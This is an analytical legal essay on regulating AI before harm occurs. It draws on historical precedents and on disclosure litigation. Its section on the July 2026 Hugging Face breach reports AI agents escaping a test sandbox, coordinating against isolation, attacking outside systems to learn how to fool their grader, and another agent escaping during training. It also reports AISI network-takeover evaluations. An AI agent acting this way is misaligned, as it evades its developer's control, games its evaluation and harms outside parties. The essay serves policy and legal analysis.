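Nuclear power is a better precedent for regulating early. Before any commercial reactor had opened in the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident at a large plant might kill 3,400 people.

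In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a group of companies start building an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said they lacked the information to be sure it would be safe. Labour unions sued. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the commission, 7–2, because the companies would need a second licence, with a firm finding of safety, before they could run the reactor. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that officials would find it hard to refuse that licence once the companies had spent the money. The commission later granted the second licence, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

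A legislature could copy this arrangement for AI by requiring one permission to train a model and another to release it. Douglas's objection would apply too, since a developer that had spent a billion dollars on training would press hard for the second permission.

### Films and the internet

Ohio set up a board of censors in 1913 because legislators feared that films would corrupt audiences and teach them crime. The board could approve only films of a "moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice Joseph McKenna called showing films "a business, pure and simple", and said films were capable of evil, but did not ask Ohio for evidence that they had caused any. The distributor had relied on the free speech clause of Ohio's constitution, because the Court did not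 yet apply the First Amendment to the states.

The Court changed its mind 37 years later. New York had withdrawn the licence for *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant woman who believes that a stranger is Saint Joseph, because it considered the film "sacrilegious". In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the justices held unanimously that films communicate ideas and remain protected when sold for profit. They accepted that films might have a greater capacity for evil than books, particularly among the young, and that this might affect how far a state could control them, but they held that this capacity could not justify nearly unlimited censorship.

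Developers can cite *Mutual Film* as a warning against calling a new medium a mere product, and the warning is fair for rules about ideas. But film also posed a physical danger. Early film stock burned fiercely, so many cities required fireproof projection booths, and *Burstyn* did not affect those rules. A court could similarly protect what a chatbot tells users about religion and still let a state require safeguards against a model attacking a power station.

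The Supreme Court gave the internet full First Amendment protection much faster. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent messages to minors online, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court struck down most of these provisions because they would also have suppressed a great deal of lawful speech between adults, and because parents could use filtering software instead. The government had also predicted that indecent material would drive people away from the internet, but Justice Stevens answered that the internet was growing at a phenomenal rate.

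After *Reno*, six justices upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check their users' ages in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). They applied intermediate scrutiny because, they reasoned, the law burdened adults only incidentally. A narrower law may therefore survive even after a broader one has been struck down.

### Microbes that might escape

In 1974 some of the biologists who had learned to move genes between organisms asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The following February, participants at an international meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment measures to the risk.

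The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in 1976. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the guidelines banned five kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. An accompanying environmental study warned that if a dangerous organism escaped and multiplied, ending the experiments "would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent".

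The guidelines were a condition of federal funding, so they did not bind companies that took none, though private companies generally followed them. The federal government has much less of this leverage over AI developers, because private investors fund most frontier models.

Some people thought the federal rules were too weak. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the moratorium. The city appointed a panel of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, who questioned scientists on both sides. In early 1977 the panel recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal ones, and the council made the panel's recommendations law. No court ruled on the moratorium, and Cambridge later became one of the world's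 main centres of biotechnology. The pause probably did little damage because it was short and the city had appointed the panel to recommend what should follow it.

The Supreme Court heard the same fears in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), a case about whether the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty could patent a bacterium he had engineered to break down crude oil. The patent office and a campaign group argued that genetic research might spread disease or even threaten the human race. Chief Justice Warren Burger described their briefs as "a gruesome parade of horribles". He wrote that the Court lacked the competence either to act on such arguments or "to brush them aside as fantasies generated by fear of the unknown", and that they belonged with Congress and the executive. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Chakrabarty could patent the bacterium.

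Burger's reasoning supports the procedural view, since he refused to let judges impose a restriction that Congress had not enacted. But the patent case involved no constitutional right, so his reasoning does not excuse judges from weighing evidence when a law burdens speech. Burger also thought the decision would make little difference to the danger. Scientists had done a great deal of genetic research without knowing whether they could patent the results, and he doubted that refusing patents would stop them.

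*Heckler* concerned the first planned release of engineered microbes outdoors. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, two Berkeley scientists, wanted to spray crops with altered bacteria that would not trigger frost. An NIH advisory committee first approved the plan 7–5. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved the new version 19–0. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and several environmental groups sued.

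Judge Wright, who had upheld the rule on leaded gasoline in *Ethyl*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the NIH had not seriously considered what would happen if the bacteria spread. The record contained one sentence on the subject, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. He kept the ban on the Berkeley test until the agency did a proper assessment, but lifted a wider ban on approving other releases. Without deciding that the bacteria were dangerous, he held that federal environmental law required the agency to study the danger before acting, even one that a congressional report had called a "low probability, high consequence risk".

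Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but warned that opponents of science could use such lawsuits to cause endless delay. His concern was reasonable, since the Berkeley scientists had planned to start in May 1984 but did not spray until the spring of 1987. By then, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a court had upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit to test altered bacteria. No ecological disaster followed the field tests. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989), a court let the NIH revise its guidelines without a new environmental study because later developments had not increased the risks.

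*Heckler* would rarely help someone who wanted to stop the release of an AI model. The environmental law applied in that case because the scientists needed a federal agency's approval, which a company usually doesn't need to release its own model.

### Encryption code

In the 1990s the US government feared that strong encryption would let foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages, so it required a licence to export encryption software. It counted posting the software on the internet as an export. When Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, the State Department told him that it was a munition.

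A trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for him. She found that the rules restrained ordinary academic work such as teaching a class or writing to colleagues online, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). It objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The rules also let anyone export a program printed in a book but not the same program on a disk.

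The panel treated source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as expression. It expressly did not hold that all software is expressive, and it did not decide whether object code, the version that a machine runs, counts as expression.

In September, less than five months after the panel's opinion, the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case, and its order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the new hearing, and Patel dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. The panel's opinion therefore has no binding force, though some lawyers cite it for the rule that code is speech.

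Peter Junger's case left a firmer precedent. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, but the rules required a licence for exports to almost all destinations (Fromer, *Constitutional Law*, 2001). In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court did not strike down the export rules. It said intermediate scrutiny should apply because code also performs functions, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the rules, which the government had relaxed. Developers can therefore cite *Junger* when they demand evidence from the government, but the court did not decide whether national security could justify a licence requirement.

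The government's prediction about encryption partly came true. Criminals and terrorists use it to hide their messages, and police forces still complain about it. But encryption also protects online banking and private conversation, and the United States decided that these benefits outweighed the harm.

### What the outcomes can prove

| Technology | Feared harm | Control | What a court said | What happened afterwards |
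|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | More of the explosions that had already killed thousands | Federal inspection from 1838, much stricter from 1852 | Congress had the power (1871) | Explosions fell sharply after 1852, on top of an earlier decline |
| Film | Crime and moral corruption | State censorship boards | Valid in 1915; film gained free speech protection in 1952 | The last state board, in Maryland, closed in 1981 |
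| Nuclear power | A large release of radiation | Federal licences to build and to operate | The safety finding could wait until the second licence (1961) | Partial meltdowns in 1966 and 1979, with no proven deaths among the public |
| Recombinant DNA | Escaped microbes | Voluntary pause, federal guidelines, local moratorium | Judges should not weigh the fears in a patent case (1980); the NIH had to study them before a release (1985) | No epidemic; regulators relaxed most of the rules |
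| Encryption | Enemies and criminals hiding messages | Export licences | Source code is protected, but the rules might still be valid (2000) | The harm occurred, and so did large benefits |
| The internet | Children seeing indecent material | Criminal penalties | Void as too broad (1997) | Children did see it; the Court upheld a narrower law in 2025 |

Opponents of regulation can point out that engineered microbes caused no epidemic and that American reactors killed no identifiable member of the public. Supporters can answer that precautions prevented these harms. The outcome alone can't show which side is right, but it sometimes helps to see what happened where precautions were weaker.

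Later evidence suggests that most of the fear of recombinant DNA was exaggerated. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and laboratories have since done vast numbers of such experiments under light rules. In work published in 1979, scientists put the genes of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. For nuclear power, the evidence suggests that the fear was better founded. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no full containment building, and its explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half the core melted in 1979, the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material.

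Relaxing a rule gradually and watching the results does not always give a clear answer. American crime rose sharply in the 1960s, as film censorship was collapsing, so a censor could have claimed that events had proved him right, though crime rose for many other reasons. The method is sensible if the first harms are likely to be small, but it would be a bad way to learn about a danger whose first instance might kill millions.

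A list of famous fears also leaves out the harms that nobody feared. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic or flammable refrigerants. More than forty years later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Anyone who studied only predicted disasters would miss cases like this one and conclude that people worry too much. The benefits that regulation prevented are also easy to miss. American regulators authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, partly because plants had become so expensive, while people continued to die from coal smoke.

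### Which technology AI resembles

A chatbot's answers are closest to film and the internet in expressive content, because people read them and may change their minds. Model weights are closer to object code than to Bernstein's source code, and Lawfare points out that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions even on source code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. A developer could answer that the program only unlocked DVDs, whereas a general model has many lawful uses.

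Fears of physical catastrophe from AI most resemble the fears about recombinant DNA in 1974. In both cases, experts in the field warned of a disaster that had not yet happened, and other experts disagreed. By contrast, boilers had already killed thousands of people, and the bombing of Hiroshima had shown what nuclear fission could do. The comparison with recombinant DNA is imperfect because a microbe can infect people by itself, while a model can cause physical harm only through a person or through equipment it controls. Biologists could also test their worst fear on mice, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a future AI system would escape human control.

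A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, as an operator can shut down a reactor, but published weights are as hard to recall as Bernstein's Snuffle encryption code or an escaped microbe. The case for regulating before harm occurs is therefore strongest for published weights. But publishing weights is also what most resembles publishing encryption code, which Bernstein and Junger went to court to defend.

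## Which AI dangers are still speculative in 2026

As of 2026, no AI model is known to have caused a mass killing, but the evidence varies widely among AI dangers. AI agents have broken into a real company's systems without anyone telling them to. Researchers have tested in a laboratory whether AI models help novices with the skills needed to make a virus, and the result was unclear. The claim that AI could cause human extinction rests only on argument and opinion. Lawyers who argue over whether AI risk is speculative therefore need to specify which risk they mean.

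### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had disabled some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out and broke into the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI says the actions were unintended and happened because the agents were trying to pass the test.

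Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

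The known damage was small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets and no other customer content. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that nobody stole critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. He added that safeguards on commercial models had stopped his staff from using them to analyse the attack, so they used an open model. Developers who oppose limits on open models will cite this incident in court.

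A good lawyer could find weaknesses in the outside investigation. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no fee but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They also relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read records too long for people to read in full. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wanted investigators to have the access that federal officials get after a plane crash. But the main facts don't depend on this investigation alone. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI did and reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own side.

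A court could therefore accept this year's breach as a documented case of AI agents evading their developer's control and attacking an outsider. Investigators have traced how it happened. But nobody knows how often such failures occur. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on November 16, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly warns that the higher figure does not mean 80 confirmed attacks. Without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, a judge also can't tell whether 80 failures is a lot.

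The breach is good evidence for rules on secure testing, monitoring and incident reports. It is much weaker evidence for a ban on publishing model weights, which would not have prevented it because the agents were running in an internal test. California also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run allegedly continued for two hours before a person stepped in. A rule requiring an automatic stop would address that delay.

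### From a breach to a catastrophe

Access to five datasets falls far short of the deaths or damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic, and no AI system is known to have caused a cyber disaster on that scale. Breaking into one technology company also does not show that agents could defeat the people who guard a power grid.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured part of that path. It built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and had also completed a second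 simulation, focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10.

In February the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Two newer models then beat the faster trend, although the measurements at the top end are based on only six long tasks.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A regulator could use these results to prove that a model can take over a small, poorly protected network. If the regulator used them to prove that a model could black out a city, it would face the objection that defeated California in *Brown*, that the state's studies did not show what it needed them to show.

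GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's most capable released model. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met its Critical threshold, meaning that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

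If the September finding is right, it would fill much of the gap that the British tests left. The August statement deserves less weight, because being unable to rule something out is not evidence that it is true. Both come from the developer. The rating also describes what the model can do, not what a member of the public can get it to do. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, its *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

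People have already used AI for serious attacks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic says it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 using its coding tool against about 30 targets, with few successful intrusions. The incident shows that somebody wants to use AI this way. Without such evidence, a court might have to infer intent, as the Supreme Court did with China in *TikTok*. But the incident doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, and no one has a good method for estimating that.

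### Biological weapons

No known attacker has killed people with a biological weapon made with an AI model's help. Terrorists have tried to make biological weapons without AI. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but killed nobody, because it had grown a harmless strain. The cult had money and trained scientists, so its failure suggests that written instructions are only part of what an attacker needs.

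*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the one the state would need to show.

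The developer in the imagined weapons case would rely mainly on this trial and could argue that the state's theory had now been tested on people and had failed. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

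The models tested are also out of date. Newer models are much more capable, and no comparable trial of a 2026 model seems to have appeared. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reached its threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for help with novel ones. This finding does not contradict the trial, because it concerns newer models and the company did not base it on a comparison of novices in a laboratory.

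Two of the four complaints about speculative harm still apply, because the harm has no record and no agreed probability. A third applies in part, since the causal path is only half shown. The fourth, that the harm must lie far in the future, is wrong because an attacker could be at work now. A court applying intermediate scrutiny might accept Anthropic's finding as enough reason for safeguards on its models. Under strict scrutiny, or a statute with a test like the one in the benzene case, the government would be wise to pay for a second trial with current models before defending a ban.

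### Extinction

Human extinction has no record, so courts would hear estimates instead, which vary with the people asked and with the question.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier run a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, debated their forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a bad future at one in four, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, gave his estimate in a post that The State of AI quotes.

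| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, a separate group | 2023 | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | Median 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
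| Dario Amodei | 2025 | The future with AI goes "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans within the decade | Above 10% |

The first two rows should worry anyone who wants to put these figures before a judge. AI cannot be more likely to cause the outcome through loss of control than through all possible ways combined, yet the researchers who were asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but he was estimating the chance that the future goes really badly, which could happen with everyone still alive.

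The low estimates of extinction risk aren't obviously more accurate than the high ones. Both groups in the tournament gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems did so in July 2025. Underestimating the pace of progress doesn't make a forecast of extinction risk wrong, but it weakens any claim that superforecasters can reliably predict AI developments.

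Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past fires and astronomers can calculate orbits, but forecasters of extinction from AI have neither similar past cases nor an accepted theory. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, goes further and has called the fear that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Hinton and Bengio disagree. In September 2026 they and other researchers published a paper on an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating.

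There is some evidence for the early part of that process. Nolan reports that Anthropic says in its stock prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". But that is the company's own account, and the later steps, runaway progress and permanent loss of human control, are still a forecast. The July breach makes loss of control more plausible, but it doesn't show that a system could stay out of control against determined opposition, let alone kill everyone.

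In federal court, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude opinions connected to the data only by the expert's own word. Hinton could probably testify about how models learn and why they sometimes pursue unintended aims, but a judge might well exclude his percentage estimate of the risk of catastrophe. These rules don't bind Congress, so the same estimate may properly influence a legislator's vote.

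### Whether developers gain from their own warnings

Much of the evidence so far comes from companies that sell AI, and their warnings can also serve as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. Such warnings may also encourage rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the charge that Anthropic exaggerated its model's cyber capabilities. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The British results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. This is a fair objection to the claim that Anthropic's model was uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't show that either model is harmless, and a regulator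 might reasonably worry about both.

The reply to the sceptics is that companies now make these statements where doing so can cost them money. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The State of AI argues that talk of extinction was an easy way for Anthropic to set its product apart until it had to put its view of the risks in a filing that its officers sign. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and a warning of uninsurable losses could deter them from buying shares.

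This reply is weaker than it looks, because the same liability encourages companies to warn about everything. A risk listed in a prospectus is harder to sue over later. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Yet the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger, since it mentions extinction only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A judge need not decide which motive was stronger, because general warnings are poor evidence either way. A specific test result is useful if outsiders can repeat the test.

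Under the rules of evidence, a party's own statements are usually admissible against it, so if OpenAI challenged a cyber law, the state could use the Critical rating. But Anthropic's prospectus is not an admission by Meta, so Meta could object if the state used it to prove what Meta's models can do.

### Two lawsuits in California

California's complaint, which accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, shows how a government can use incidents without relying on the larger forecasts. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and called the breach "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety. The complaint calls OpenAI's public statements self-serving, but its most striking number, the 80 losses of control,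 also comes from OpenAI. These positions are fairly consistent, because an admission that hurts the company is more believable than an excuse.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the California attorney general's suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. That may have some force as a defence, but it also gives legislators an argument for a rule that covers every lab.

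Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had gone much further, asking the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They cite the cyberattacks and the companies' own statements that AI could one day destroy humanity. The federal rule that defeated the collider plaintiffs does not bind a state court. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms, and in 2023 California's highest court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on a similar basis.

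Even if the groups are allowed to sue, their evidence supports a narrower order than the freeze they want. A judge who believed every reported incident could require the companies to test models in secure conditions and stop a run when an agent escapes. To justify a freeze, she would have to rely on the forecasts of catastrophe and consider how much safer the public would be if five companies stopped while every other developer continued.

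## Whether developers can be made to disclose their risks

If courts struck down the duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, little would remain of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Developers can object that the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court stopped a state from making schoolchildren salute the flag. Companies have a similar right, yet governments have long made them print ingredients on food and warnings on medicines. A court would have to decide whether requiring a developer to disclose its safety plan is more like requiring a warning label or requiring a flag salute.

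### When a business has to speak

Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised for clients among women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio reprimand him for the omission. It held that a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since applied this lenient test to disclosure rules with other aims, such as protecting health.

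The Supreme Court limited the *Zauderer* test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or cheap abortions, and unlicensed centres to post a notice that they had no licence. By five votes to four, the Court found both requirements probably unconstitutional. The abortion notice did not qualify for *Zauderer* because it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and concerned a controversial subject. The licence notice failed even that lenient test because California had not shown that the notice would remedy a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical".

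A developer can therefore argue that a risk is speculative even under the test most favorable to the state. But the justices also said they did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", and California would argue that its AI law belongs in that category.

Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to required statements that are commercial speech (roughly, speech about a product or a sale) but do not qualify for *Zauderer*, and strict scrutiny to those that are not commercial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of California's AB 587, which made large social media companies report how they defined and policed subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), the law originally required at least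 161 separate disclosures. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made a company "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State".

A subject can be controversial without being political. In 2023 the same court rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller Roundup because scientists disputed it, according to Legal Newsline's *California's 'ventriloquist' act has business world on its knee*.

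### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. California defends the law as a way to inform consumers rather than to prevent a catastrophe, and none of the topics concerns weapons or loss of control.

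Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three claims:

- The law compels it to speak, and indirectly tries to influence the views its chatbot Grok expresses.
- The law takes its property without compensation by making it publish trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's phrase, a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".
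- The law is unconstitutionally vague, because it does not define terms such as "dataset" and its list of topics is not exhaustive.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, which would have required xAI to show that it would probably win. In his order, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a model had trained on medical data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to suggest that California was trying to change what Grok says.

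In his order, Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, although Mondaq reports that he applied *Zauderer*. He thought the law might satisfy *Zauderer*, but chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. California's victory was narrow, because he found "a distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would win on free speech, and said that evidence might yet show the summaries to be of little use to consumers.

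xAI's trade-secret and vagueness claims fared worse. Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had argued in general terms and had not shown how its data differed from its competitors'. On the vagueness claim, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California called the summaries "classic commercial speech" in its reply, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

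Several outside groups filed briefs for the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label. They argued that xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech, as speech that only proposes a sale, comes from advertising cases and does not suit reports required by law. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, asked in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about products. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* describes a brief from the magazine's publisher, which wants the information for its reporters. The publisher also has a stake in what developers disclose because it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles.

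At the hearing on November 18, 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the law remains in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

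Forrest's question is serious because a state that may require companies to disclose any fact buyers might like to know could demand their executives' political affiliations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had used that example against California's climate laws. Bernal recognised part of the problem, noting that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the frontier laws. Such a ruling from the Ninth Circuit could endanger California's law, but it would not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. A ruling for California would not guarantee that its frontier law survives either, because a training-data summary describes what a company has already done, while a safety plan also deals with events that may never happen.

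xAI's suit against Colorado, filed on April 9, 2026, concerned a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, lists four claims. xAI argued that the law would compel disclosures and make it alter Grok's answers, that it regulated business outside Colorado, that its key terms were vague, and that it denied equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity. Because Colorado then replaced the law, the version that xAI attacked never took effect and the suit has set no precedent on disclosure.

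### Whether a safety plan is a fact or an opinion

Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026), which matters more for catastrophic risk. The case concerned two California climate laws. SB 253 makes companies with revenue above $1 billion report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would have made companies with revenue above $500 million publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and their plans for dealing with them.

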